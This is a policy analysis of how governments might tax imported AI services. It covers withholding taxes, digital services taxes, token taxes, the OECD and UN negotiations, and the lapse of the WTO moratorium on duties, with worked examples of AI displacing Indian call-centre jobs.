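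Rich countries' resistance to withholding taxes on services may be softening a little. The Dutch government is consulting on their use in its tax treaties (Ku, Kleimann and Gu, 2026, *Netherlands considers tax treaty policy shift on service withholding taxes*).

### A large market but no office

Some countries have changed their income tax laws so that a foreign company can owe tax because it has many local customers. India, Indonesia, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia have adopted such rules, often called "significant economic presence". India's test uses revenue and user numbers.

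These rules make the company taxable but do not determine how much of its profit the country can tax. The usual method assigns profit to the places where a company has its staff, assets and risks. An AI company serving Nigeria from abroad has its researchers and chips elsewhere, so this method would assign Nigeria almost no profit. Tax treaties also usually override the rules that make the company taxable, and a government may struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country to seize.

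Kenya avoids the profit calculation by assuming that a foreign digital company's profit is 10 percent of its Kenyan sales. It taxes that profit at 30 percent, which comes to 3 percent of sales. Nigeria collects its version through a withholding tax. Both are legally income taxes, but they work much like a tax on revenue.

An AI supplier that moves its computing into a country to avoid a customs duty might become liable for corporate income tax there. A server the supplier owns can count as a fixed place of business. Rented space in somebody else's data centre usually does not, so a supplier can often avoid both the duty and the income tax by renting.

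### Digital services taxes and India's levies

Governments designed most digital services taxes for advertising platforms and online marketplaces, before anyone sold chatbot subscriptions. Hebous and colleagues compare nine of them, including these six:

| Tax | Rate | What it covers | AI subscriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5 percent | Online advertising | No |
| France | 3 percent | Online advertising and intermediation | No |
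| United Kingdom | 2 percent | Social media, search engines and marketplaces | Probably not |
| Turkey | 5 percent, falling to 2.5 percent in January 2027 | Advertising, intermediation, user data, streaming and some cloud computing | Possibly, as cloud computing |
| Nepal | 2 percent | All digital services, from foreign suppliers only | Yes |
| India, 2020 to 2024 | 2 percent | All digital services and goods sold on platforms, from foreign suppliers only | Yes, while it lasted |

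If an AI company showed ads to its chatbot's free users, most of these taxes could cover the ad revenue, which a customs duty on the chatbot's price would miss.

Nepal's tax is close to a customs duty on foreign digital services, since Nepali suppliers do not pay it. Nepal introduced it in July 2022, while the moratorium was in force. India's 2020 levy worked the same way. Both governments thus used a different legal form to do much of what the moratorium seemed to forbid, although a tax on foreigners alone can still conflict with a country's commitments on services.

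From 2016, Indian businesses withheld a 6 percent levy from their payments to foreign companies for online advertising. In 2020 India added a 2 percent levy that applied directly to foreign sellers. It abolished the 2 percent levy from 1 August 2024 and the advertising levy from 1 April 2025.

The Indian government repealed the 2 percent levy first, saying that businesses found it unclear and burdensome. It later dropped the advertising levy while trying to avoid new US tariffs, and cited uncertainty in the world economy. The United States had already threatened tariffs over the 2 percent levy, so US pressure probably mattered in both cases. India gave up its tax on foreign AI subscriptions as that market was starting to grow.

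Digital services taxes raise less than 0.1 percent of tax revenue in most countries that have them. They are fairly easy to administer because few companies pay them. In Britain, 18 groups paid the tax for 2020–21, and five accounted for about 90 percent of the revenue.

Foreign companies may bear only a small part of these taxes. A forecast made before France introduced its tax put 55 percent of the burden on consumers, 40 percent on businesses that use the platforms and 5 percent on the large internet companies. Hebous and colleagues found that imports of digital services fell relative to imports of other services after countries adopted such taxes, which is consistent with higher prices for buyers. But their measure covers computer services, and trade statistics generally record advertising, the main target of these taxes, separately.

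In theory, a platform with almost no running costs might absorb all of a tax on its revenue, because the tax would not change its most profitable price. But AI suppliers use computing power for every answer. The tax leaves them less from each sale to cover that cost, which gives them a reason to charge more.

### Taxes on tokens

Some people have proposed taxing the use of AI directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in an interview with Axios in May 2025 that about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. Others have suggested taxing tokens, the units in which suppliers bill.

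A fixed tax per token would fall most heavily on cheap models. A tax of 1 dollar per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of output from Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, but only 2 percent to output from its Fable 5.1, which costs five times as much. If competition halved prices, the tax would double as a share of the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price, as Amodei suggested, avoids this problem.

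It also matters which government collects the tax. If the United States charged 3 percent on its AI companies' sales, customers in Jakarta might help pay for benefits to Americans. If each customer's country collected the tax instead, Indonesia would receive 3 dollars on a 100-dollar subscription sold there. Amodei was speaking about the effects of AI on American jobs, so his proposal does not settle this question for importing countries.

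Unlike a customs duty, a tax on use can cover a foreign model that runs in a local data centre, where no answers cross the border. But only the supplier knows how many tokens it has processed, so a tax office would have to rely on the supplier's records. A company that runs an open model on its own computers buys no AI service that could be taxed.

Some countries already impose levies on other digital services. France taxes music and video streaming, and Canada and Denmark require streaming services to support domestic culture. The money often goes to local film or music. A government could similarly charge AI suppliers and spend the money on, for example, data in local languages. As Hebous and colleagues note about proposals to "tax AI", the important economic question is who ends up bearing the tax.

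### The same imports under each tax

The next table applies each tax to 2 billion dollars of AI imports, the same amount as in the earlier duty example. It assumes that businesses buy three-quarters of the total and that nobody buys less because of the tax.

| Tax | Yield | Who hands over the money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duty at 10 percent | 200 million dollars | The importer, or a bank | Trade promises, classification and origin |
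| VAT at 11 percent | 55 million dollars | The foreign seller, or a bank | Businesses reclaim it |
| Withholding tax at 10 percent, on business purchases | 150 million dollars | The business buyer | Tax treaties |
| Article 12B at 3 to 4 percent | 60–80 million dollars | The buyer, or a bank | No treaty in force contains it |
| Income tax on a market presence | Close to nothing, unless the law assumes a profit | The foreign supplier | Treaties and the division of profit |
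| Digital services tax or AI revenue tax at 3 percent | 60 million dollars | The foreign supplier | Most existing taxes exclude AI subscriptions; US retaliation |

The customs duty raises the most mainly because its rate is higher. A 10 percent digital services tax on the same sales would also raise 200 million dollars. Governments keep taxes on revenue low because suppliers owe them even when they make a loss, and because much of the cost can fall on local buyers. Both problems apply equally to a duty.

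VAT is the only one of these taxes designed to leave business costs unchanged, although it looks weak in this comparison. The 55 million excludes the VAT on what businesses then sell to consumers. Countries with many exempt or unregistered buyers would collect more.

### The OECD plan

The OECD's Pillar One plan, which governments never brought into force, was meant to replace digital services taxes with a shared rule. It would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit that the largest multinationals earn above a margin of 10 percent. The IMF estimated that it would have covered fewer than 100 groups and moved less than 2 percent of global profits.

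OpenAI and Anthropic would have owed little or nothing under Pillar One so far, because neither has earned a profit margin of 10 percent over a full year. The plan would have worked well for taxing AI rents only once they appeared in a company's overall profit.

Interest in the talks revived in 2026. In May, the G7 governments said they expected a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In the autumn, the countries in the talks asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, but such a plan is still far from a new taxing right.

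### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries have put more hope in the UN, where they have more influence over the agenda. Governments there are negotiating a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one of them on cross-border services. The negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026). The texts are due to go to the General Assembly in the second half of 2027 (United Nations, *Workstream II Co-Leads’ Draft Issues Note*, 2025).

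The negotiators' draft services protocol, published on 20 July 2026, would let a country tax automated digital services if the payment comes from that country, or if the end users or their data are there. An AI subscription would very probably qualify. Companies could choose to pay tax on a "reasonable allocation" of profit, a term the draft does not define precisely. ICTD warns that a group could exploit this by leaving little profit in the company that sells the service.

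The protocol might also limit the taxes countries can impose on their own. It covers digital services taxes, equalisation levies and excise taxes, which might include a token tax, so its maximum rates could apply to all of these. The draft leaves those rates blank. A country with few treaties can now set whatever rates it likes, so signing might mean giving up revenue in exchange for a better chance that suppliers can subtract the tax at home.

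The protocol's effect on existing treaties is still undecided. Those treaties cover more than 80 percent of world trade in services, so a protocol that left them unchanged would have little overall effect. South Centre's *SC Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services, 26 August 2026* (2026) argues that the protocol should override conflicting treaties or force countries to renegotiate them by a deadline. More than 100 civil society groups and unions want guarantees that the protocol will not lock countries into the present tax system, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026).

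The largest gap for AI is that the United States has left the talks, so the protocol would not change US tax treaties or oblige the US government to give its companies credit for tax paid abroad. It could still apply to suppliers based in countries that sign, including subsidiaries through which US companies sell.

The negotiators are meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December with a revised draft of the main convention, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The familiar divisions have continued there. In a debate on harmful tax practices, African countries wanted to change the draft so that governments would "adopt" measures rather than "explore" them, but Mexico and several European countries opposed the change, according to the Tax Justice Network's live updates page, *UN tax convention* (2025).

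### The EU's proposed levy

The EU is considering a 3 percent levy of its own as part of its budget for 2028 to 2034. It would apply to companies with at least 50 million euros of digital turnover in the EU and more than 750 million worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a US group that opposes the levy, estimates that it would raise about 35 billion euros over the seven years.

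The levy would cover online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to pay it, but the draft does not cover their subscriptions or their charges for model use. EU leaders hope to agree on the wider budget by the end of December, and the directive on the levy is due to return to ministers in 2027. EU tax laws generally need the consent of every member government, and proposals for a digital tax from 2018 are still on hold.

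## Would taxing AI imports spread the gains from automation?

Taxing AI imports would probably spread only a small part of the gains from automation. As long as foreign AI is much cheaper than local workers, most of the gain goes to the businesses that use it and their customers, and a government can already tax both. A duty would do more if a few suppliers could charge almost as much for AI as businesses pay the workers it replaces. Parminder Jeet Singh thinks AI is moving toward this, and he makes the strongest case for keeping the right to charge duties.

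### Singh's case and Lee's warning

Singh expects US and Chinese companies to own nearly all of the ten largest AI platforms. As AI replaces workers, these companies would earn money that used to go to wages. The US and Chinese governments could tax them heavily and pay for a basic income. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who would be among those taxed, have talked about such a scheme. Other governments would also need to support displaced workers, but they would have no AI giants to tax. Singh therefore wants them to keep at least the right to tax AI at the border.

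He builds on *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 New York Times essay by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. Lee predicted that software would replace bank tellers, telemarketers, paralegals and many others. He wanted governments to support people who retrained or did useful volunteer work, such as taking older people to the doctor. He proposed high taxes on AI companies to pay for this and to make up for the income tax that displaced workers no longer paid.

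Lee thought the plan could work in the United States and China. Any other country would have to negotiate with whichever of the two supplied its AI, and would "essentially become that country's economic dependent". It would receive welfare money in return for letting the supplier's companies keep profiting from its people.

Lee's forecast about countries has held up better than his explanation. He expected companies with the most users to collect the most data, build the best products and so attract still more users. He named seven companies that were already benefiting, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which are now two of the largest sellers of AI. An early lead in data evidently did not keep these newcomers out, though both are American, which fits his forecast about countries.

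Singh offers border taxes as a way to avoid the dependence Lee described, though Lee did not discuss such taxes. The argument has spread in India. Just before the Yaoundé conference, Swadeshi Jagran Manch, an economic nationalist group affiliated with the Hindu nationalist RSS, called for an end to the moratorium, partly so that India could tax AI, according to Rediff's *Swadeshi Jagran Manch Urges End to Moratorium on Digital Product Tariffs* (2026). The group's own statement also presents a tax on AI services as a way to save jobs.

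### Where the profits are now

Nvidia, whose chips run most leading AI models, makes the largest known profits from AI. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of 115.8 billion dollars, net income of 65.3 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Few manufacturers keep nearly as much of each sale, so a large part of the profit is almost certainly rent.

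OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue and $11.5 billion in operating losses in the third quarter. Nvidia's profit was more than twice their combined revenue. The two companies have also committed much of their future revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. That is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, although its revenue is growing fast.

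Cloud companies probably earn some rent as well. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $40 billion on sales of about $108 billion in 2024, but Amazon does not report how much of this comes from AI. Firms that build applications on other companies' models are the most vulnerable because they depend on suppliers that can become competitors, as Anthropic did for the legal software company Spellbook.

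A duty on AI services would apply to the sales of companies that, as a group, do not yet earn rent. While chips are scarce, it would hardly reduce Nvidia's rent. Governments could instead put duties on chips, which the moratorium never covered because they are physical goods. But India and Indonesia have promised duty-free trade in chips under the Information Technology Agreement, and a duty on them would make local computing more expensive.

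Singh accepts that most of the profits are still to come and suggests looking at share prices instead. By his count, AI-related companies make up nearly a third of the value of the US stock market. Those prices reflect the expectations of investors, who include people and funds all over the world. The income is also a little more widely spread than he suggests, because TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and SK Hynix in South Korea supplies much of the memory.

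If model developers start to earn large rents, the countries that import AI could lose a great deal. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates a country like Britain, assuming that it pays foreign owners of AI rent equal to about an eighth of its output. In the simulation, foreigners gradually came to own about 70 percent of the country's capital. Corporate taxes and taxes on robots or tokens mostly did not fall on the rent, while a digital services tax or a withholding tax did.

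A customs duty that suppliers absorbed would work in much the same way. Wossnig's simulation supports Singh on which taxes could reach the rent, but not on how large the rent will be, because Wossnig chose its size.

The United States has much more to tax. If Nvidia pays 15 percent of its profit in tax, governments collect about 11.5 billion dollars for that quarter, most of it going to the United States. A 10 percent duty on AI services would raise at most about 0.9 billion dollars a year in India. But the US government has not set any of its AI tax revenue aside for displaced workers. Wossnig lists several US proposals, including a 10 percent surcharge on token charges that the head of the search company DuckDuckGo wants to reserve for these workers. One objection is that a tax on American providers would help their foreign competitors, which gives even the US government a reason to keep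 such taxes low.

### What happens when AI replaces one worker

Suppose an Indian bank employs a call-centre agent to help its Indian customers. The agent costs 400 dollars a month, including social contributions. A foreign AI service can do the same work for 100 dollars, of which the supplier spends 25 on computing. The analysis below applies real tax rules to these illustrative figures.

The bank replaces the agent and saves 300 dollars a month, which it can keep as profit or pass on to customers through lower fees. The other 100 dollars go abroad. If the agent finds no other work, India's income falls by 100 dollars a month. If the agent's next job produces more than that, India is better off overall, even though the agent may earn much less than before.

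The Indian government loses little direct tax. Under the default rules, Indians with incomes of up to 1.2 million rupees a year pay no income tax, and a call-centre agent usually earns far less. Most of the social contributions go into the worker's own retirement savings. The government loses some GST because the agent has less to spend. But if the bank keeps the 300 dollars as profit, it owes about 75 dollars more in corporate tax, so the government could collect more tax overall.

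Richer countries stand to lose more tax revenue when AI replaces workers. Wossnig notes that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across the OECD. For a job that costs 400 dollars, that would be about 133 dollars, more than the 75 dollars of extra corporate tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers also save payroll tax when they replace staff with AI. Lee's worry about the tax base therefore applies more to Europe, or to middle-income countries with many formal jobs, than to India.

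A 10 percent duty would raise 10 dollars on the AI service, compared with the 400 dollars the agent used to cost. Revenue would grow as AI spread, but the number of people who needed support would grow with it, so this ratio would stay the same.

A higher duty could not close the gap either. At 300 percent, the AI service would cost the bank as much as the agent did, and the government would collect 300 dollars, still 100 dollars less than the agent cost. At any higher rate, the bank would go back to the agent, which would protect the job but raise no money.

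The case for a duty is much stronger if the supplier has no competitors and can charge the full 400 dollars, leaving none of the saving in India. A 10 percent duty would then raise about 36 dollars, all of it from the supplier, because the bank would rather employ the agent than pay more than 400. A duty is therefore most useful when AI is expensive and the supplier's costs are low. At present prices, the 300 dollars that stay with the bank and its customers are easier to tax.

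### India's exposed exports

The example changes when customers are abroad, as they are for much of India's software and business-services industry. Suppose an Indian outsourcing company charges a US client 600 dollars a month for an agent. The agent costs 400, and the other 200 cover rent, management and profit in India. The table assumes the agent finds no other work.

| What happens | Change in India's income | Raised by a 10 percent Indian duty |
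|---|---|---|
| An Indian bank replaces an agent who serves Indian customers | −100 dollars | 10 dollars |
| The outsourcing company replaces its agent and keeps the 600-dollar contract | −100 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Competition forces the outsourcing company to cut its price to 300 dollars | −400 dollars | 10 dollars |
| The US client ends the contract and buys the AI itself | −600 dollars | 0 |

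India loses most in the last case, where a US company buys AI from another US company. India's duty raises nothing there because no import enters India. In the two middle cases, the duty adds to an exporter's costs unless India refunds it. A tax on AI imports is therefore badly suited to the jobs India has most reason to worry about.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) thought call centres and similar services could replace some of the factory jobs that helped East Asia grow rich. But they warned that work a company can outsource may also be easier to automate.

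Investors have started to worry too. Singh reports that a new Anthropic release set off a fall in US software shares, and that India's Nifty IT index, which tracks the country's large technology companies, fell by a fifth in February 2026. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so these falls do not show that India has lost exports. Indian companies could also use AI to win more work.

India exported about 328 billion dollars of digitally delivered services in 2025. A duty that raised 940 million dollars a year, the top of the range for India, would bring in the equivalent of about 0.3 percent of those exports. India could easily lose more than the duty raised if other governments responded with duties of their own, or if Indian exporters lost a little business because AI cost them more.

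Singh instead thinks India's government should stop basing its trade policy on protecting exports of coding, business processing and software, because he expects AI companies to take over much of that work. If he is right, India would have less to lose from other countries' duties, but it would also have fewer exports to pay for imported AI.

### When cheap AI makes a country poorer

*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can't borrow more from abroad and where wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept. Using foreign AI in a local call centre adds no exports, so the economy can pay for it only if households buy fewer traded goods. In the paper's figures for Brazil, households spend about 36 cents of every dollar on traded goods, so to free up one dollar they must cut their total spending by about $2.75. Local businesses lose customers as a result.

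By his formula, if local services paid 5 percent of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, Brazil's national income would fall by about 4.6 percent. Cheaper services would make up for some of this loss. If the price of AI kept falling, consumers might even buy more than before, despite lower incomes.

Whether AI reduces the country's real output depends on what it costs compared with the worker it replaces. In Brazil's local services, real output falls if AI costs more than about 15 percent of what the worker costs. For the call-centre agent who costs 400 dollars, the limit would be about 58 dollars, so replacing the agent for 100 would reduce output. For exporters, the limit is about 66 percent, because lower costs let them sell more abroad. The same formulas give Mexico limits of about 17 percent for local services and 45 percent for exporters.

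These results depend heavily on assumptions about the labour market. Levy Yeyati finds that cost-saving AI raises output if displaced workers all find other jobs, even at lower pay. He also fixes the lowest acceptable wage in terms of traded goods, so a weaker currency can't make local workers cheaper. His figures for the two economies date from 2014, and he did not observe what companies pay for AI or how many tasks it has taken over. His thresholds therefore show when the danger arises, but they can't be used to judge how close either country is to it.

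His model partly supports Singh on who would pay a duty. If the AI supplier always gets a fifth of the saving and the bank gets the rest, the price is 100 dollars without a duty. With a 10 percent duty, the supplier would cut its price to about 93 dollars and the bank would pay 102, so the supplier would bear more than three-quarters of the duty. This describes a large customer that negotiates, and fits less well when a supplier charges the same list price worldwide.

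Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, also treat AI as an imported input whose supplier may have market power. In their main model, displaced workers crowd into other jobs, which lowers their pay. A country can end up worse off if the supplier's fees are high enough. They conclude that AI prices need to fall along with costs, and that displaced workers need to find productive work elsewhere.

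In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a duty that slightly raises the price of AI brings no jobs back and makes goods more expensive, because firms either replace a whole group of workers or keep them all. In the call-centre example, a 10 percent duty raises the price of the AI service to 110 dollars, and the bank still has no reason to rehire someone for 400. The displaced agent may also pay higher bank fees. In simpler models, making AI less attractive sometimes helps these workers, and Athey and Scott Morton mention a tariff as an example.

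Higher AI prices may have one temporary benefit, which is to slow adoption while people find other work. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) used US data to study how an AI company that cared about society should set its prices. They found that prices close to cost were most efficient, but that a company mainly concerned about the labour market should charge more than the most profitable price in the short run, especially if its AI might displace low-paid workers. A duty could also slow adoption, but only if it were high enough to change what employers do.

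### What users would give up

Any duty that buyers pay also reduces the gains of people who benefit from cheap AI. Some of the best evidence of those gains comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), for which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. With an AI assistant, agents solved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the less experienced gained most. The assistant advised agents rather than replacing them, and it used a much weaker model than those on sale now.

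The benefits aren't automatic. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) found that giving small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser had no average effect on their results. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. A 2025 World Bank study in Nigeria found that secondary-school students learned considerably more English and other material in a six-week after-school programme that used a chatbot.

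Much of this gain comes from free chatbots, which a duty would not affect. A duty would do the most harm to paid use by small businesses. Korinek and Stiglitz are generally worried about AI's effect on poor countries, but they see large possible gains for farmers, who could use AI to decide what to plant and how to treat their crops.

Open-weight models also weaken the claim that other countries must pay whatever US companies ask. Athey and Scott Morton say these models might keep prices down, as might new competitors and companies that quickly copy the leaders. A bank that can run an open model for $60 won't pay a foreign supplier $400, so suppliers are less likely to keep most of the gain from replacing ordinary office work.

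### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Lee's warning about dependence applies even if prices are low today. A country that stops training call-centre staff, programmers or accountants may find it expensive to start again, and AI suppliers could then charge more. Athey and Scott Morton raise this as an open question, and Levy Yeyati works out the mechanism.

In his pricing rule, the supplier's price depends on what the customer would pay without AI. Suppose the bank's suppliers of trained staff have gone, and replacing the AI service would now cost 600 dollars instead of 400. If the supplier still gets a fifth of the saving, its price rises from 100 to 140 dollars, although its own costs have not changed. Each bank acts sensibly when it replaces its staff, because its decision alone hardly affects how many trained workers the country has, but together the banks weaken everyone's bargaining position.

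A competing supplier would limit the price increase. If the bank could switch to another service for 110 dollars, including the cost of moving, the first supplier could not charge 140. Rules that make it easy to change suppliers might therefore protect a country better than a duty, because they would keep the price down, while a duty would at best recover some of the increase.

Suppliers could also change how they charge. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a company with market power charges for both access and use, and raises one charge if a government limits the other. A duty on usage charges alone would give suppliers a similar reason to shift income into other fees.

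### Would the money reach the workers who lose?

Duty revenue goes into the general budget, so a government would still have to find the people who lost out and pay them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that developing countries often have weak social protection, and that no international system exists to compensate losers in one country when the winners are in another. A border tax would be a crude substitute for such a system, and foreign companies would contribute only to the extent that they absorbed the tax instead of passing it on to buyers.

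The government would struggle to identify everyone harmed by automation. It could find a call-centre agent who lost a registered job more easily than a graduate whom an outsourcing company would have hired five years earlier, or a café owner near a closed office. If exporters account for most of the lost jobs, the need for support would also be greatest where the duty raises the least money.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that governments in poorer countries rely less on cash transfers and more on spending that creates jobs, such as in health care, education, care for older people and infrastructure. Athey and Scott Morton also mention teaching and nursing as jobs that displaced workers could take. Unlike a duty, such spending can help people who lost work in export industries as well as those who lost it in industries that sell at home.

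The duty would pay for only a small programme. The 130–940 million dollars India might collect would fund about 27,000 to 196,000 jobs at the agent's old cost of 4,800 dollars a year. India's technology and business-services industry employs nearly 6 million people, so even the higher figure would cover only about 3 percent of them.

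## Does the right to levy duties give developing states bargaining power?

The right to levy duties gives developing states some bargaining power, but less than they had before the moratorium lapsed. WTO members had to renew the moratorium by consensus, so even the smallest could block it for everyone. Now groups of governments promise one another duty-free treatment, and a government that refuses withholds only duty-free access to its own market. That gives India some bargaining power and Malawi very little. Nobody has reported a developing country obtaining computing power, access to AI models or new taxing rights in exchange for a promise not to levy duties.

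### The promises that remain

| Promise | Who makes it | What stays duty-free | How long | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on Electronic Commerce | 66 or 67 WTO members, without the United States, India and Brazil | Signal and content sent between members | No end date, but not yet in force | Does not cover internal taxes |
| Joint statement | 23 WTO members, including the United States | Signal and content sent between members | Since 8 May 2026 | Possibly none |
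| African free trade area's digital trade protocol | Its state parties | Digital products that originate in the area | No end date | Products from elsewhere |
| US reciprocal trade agreements | Ten partners, each separately | Signal and content | No end date, once in force | Indonesia's and Malaysia's expressly allow internal taxes |

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is the largest of these. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a press release from the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments, reports 66 members with about 70 percent of world trade. Jose counts 67 for the same announcement, probably by including the European Union, which is a WTO member alongside its 27 states.

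The E-Commerce agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th government deposits its acceptance, according to Third World Network. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) reports that members hope to reach that point by mid-2027. If the EU's acceptance counts for all 27 of its states, as it did for the WTO's agreement on customs procedures, 18 others would be enough, so a few reluctant developing countries could not delay the start. Once in force, the agreement bans duties with no end date, but a member can leave by written notice.

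The joint statement already applies, but it is only a statement. Jose notes that trade agreements often contain exceptions, which let a government justify a measure that would otherwise break its promise. Governments that sign a text without exceptions may be giving up that defence, a concern she raises about both the joint statement and some of the US deals.

The African protocol leaves governments the most freedom. A state party must admit an AI assistant duty-free if it originates in another state party, but may charge a duty on one from California. Many cases will be harder to decide. For example, if a company in Lagos builds its assistant on a US model, whether the product counts as African depends on the rules of origin.

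In the ten US agreements, Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan each promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, including content, and to support a permanent moratorium at the WTO. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a compilation by a US technology lobby, reproduces the clauses.

The no-duty promise is mutual only in the texts with Argentina, Malaysia and Taiwan. In the other seven, only the partner makes it. This could matter because President Trump has announced a 100 percent tariff on foreign-made films (Foley 2026, *Trump's Goal for the WTO*, Public Citizen).

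### Does the agreement belong to the WTO?

Participants in the Agreement on Electronic Commerce asked the General Council in February and December 2025 to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO treaty, which lists agreements among only some members. They did not get the required consensus, so in Yaoundé they adopted interim arrangements instead. Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis* described the plan as a binding treaty that would expire once the agreement became part of the WTO framework.

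The participants also chose the WTO's Director-General as depositary, the official who receives governments' acceptances, and asked the WTO Secretariat to service the agreement. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO’s institutional sanctity?*, argues that acting as depositary exceeds the Director-General's mandate. The WTO's founding treaty makes the Director-General depositary of WTO agreements, and an agreement outside Annex 4 is not a WTO agreement. Mohamadieh adds that the participants could have chosen one of their own governments as depositary.

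Governments that often disagree with one another have criticized the arrangement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan told the July General Council it had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected to participants using WTO staff and officials without the members' consent. India warned of a precedent. Singapore and China defended the arrangements, and Okonjo-Iweala said WTO rules did not prevent her from accepting the role. Trade β Blog reports that in October the United States said she had no authority to accept it, and the EU disagreed.

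Okonjo-Iweala is right that the treaty does not expressly forbid it. The critics' better point is that every member helps pay for the Secretariat, including those that refused consent.

The dispute over adding the agreement to the WTO rulebook hardly affects the duties. India and others can keep it out but cannot stop the participants from applying it to one another, because a treaty binds the governments that ratify it whether or not the WTO lists it. The participants have also set up their own procedure for appeals. A separate agreement on investment has 131 participants. Opponents have also blocked that one, 12 times in all and with India acting alone at least once, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

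A veto over WTO rules may still have some value. Many members want to make plurilateral agreements a normal part of the WTO. India has proposed safeguards for these agreements in the reform talks and could trade its consent for those safeguards. But that bargain would concern how the WTO works and would not bring India computing power or tax revenue.

### What a refusal withholds

If every country outside the United States charged a 10 percent duty on its purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, the duties would raise at most about 5.7 billion dollars a year. When renewal required consensus, Nigeria could have removed the barrier to all of these duties by objecting. Today its refusal exposes the companies only to a Nigerian duty, which would raise between 10 and 90 million dollars, less than a sixtieth of the 5.7 billion.

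However, the old threat to veto the moratorium's renewal was weaker than the 5.7 billion dollar figure suggests. A veto allowed other countries to charge duties but did not require them to, and hardly any wanted to. The moratorium lapsed in March, and US companies have paid no duties on electronic transmissions since. Its supporters lost the certainty that transmissions would stay duty-free, which businesses value but would not pay billions for.

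A government that refuses to promise duty-free treatment today also cannot easily trade that promise to several partners in turn, because WTO members must generally treat their trading partners alike. Free trade areas are the main exception, and the African protocol can rely on it. The US deals probably cannot, because they leave US tariffs on most of the partner's goods. So China could complain if Malaysia let in US chatbots duty-free but charged a duty on Chinese ones. The same rule may prevent the 23 members of the joint statement from refusing duty-free treatment to countries that promised nothing.

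### Promises made under threat of tariffs

Since 2025 the United States has sought promises not to levy duties on electronic transmissions from one country at a time, and in return it has mostly offered to reduce the harm it threatened. Giardini's *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (2025) examined the tariff deals for Digital Policy Alert, a database of governments' digital rules. According to Jose, who counts nine partners in the study, the United States threatened higher tariffs on other goods to obtain digital promises and did not open its own market in return.

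Giardini also looked at looser texts, such as a joint fact sheet with South Korea. Across all the texts, ten contained a pledge to support a permanent moratorium and five contained a promise not to charge duties. By August 2026, all ten agreements in CCIA's list contained both commitments.

*The New Containment Doctrine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same method for digital regulation, which tariff threats turn from a domestic choice into something to concede in trade talks. A customs duty on AI fits this pattern well. A government loses little by giving up a tax it has never charged, so promising not to charge it is an easy way to avoid a tariff on its exports of shoes or palm oil.

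The terms varied, which suggests there was some room to bargain. Giardini concludes that a government did not have to accept every kind of digital promise to get a deal. Britain kept its digital services tax. Switzerland and Liechtenstein stated only an intention not to charge duties. Malaysia and Indonesia obtained a clause confirming that they may impose internal taxes on electronic transmissions if the taxes follow WTO non-discrimination rules. Malaysia's 6 percent service tax on digital services raised about $387 million in 2024, so the right to charge such taxes is worth more than most countries could hope to collect from a duty on AI.

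Other clauses narrow that right. All ten partners promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact". A tax that applies only to companies with high turnover could fall mostly on US companies without naming them, and the United States might call this discrimination in fact. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) notes that the agreements leave open whether a discriminatory effect is enough or whether intent is required.

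### Indonesia's bargain

Indonesia gave up more than the others because it had done more to prepare for charging digital duties. It had a tariff heading for digital products, a declaration procedure and a public plan to start charging them after 2026. In July 2025 it promised to eliminate the tariff lines and suspend the declarations. It also agreed to cut most of its tariffs on US goods and buy US aircraft, energy and farm products. In exchange for these commitments, the United States lowered its threatened tariff on Indonesian goods from 32 to 19 percent.

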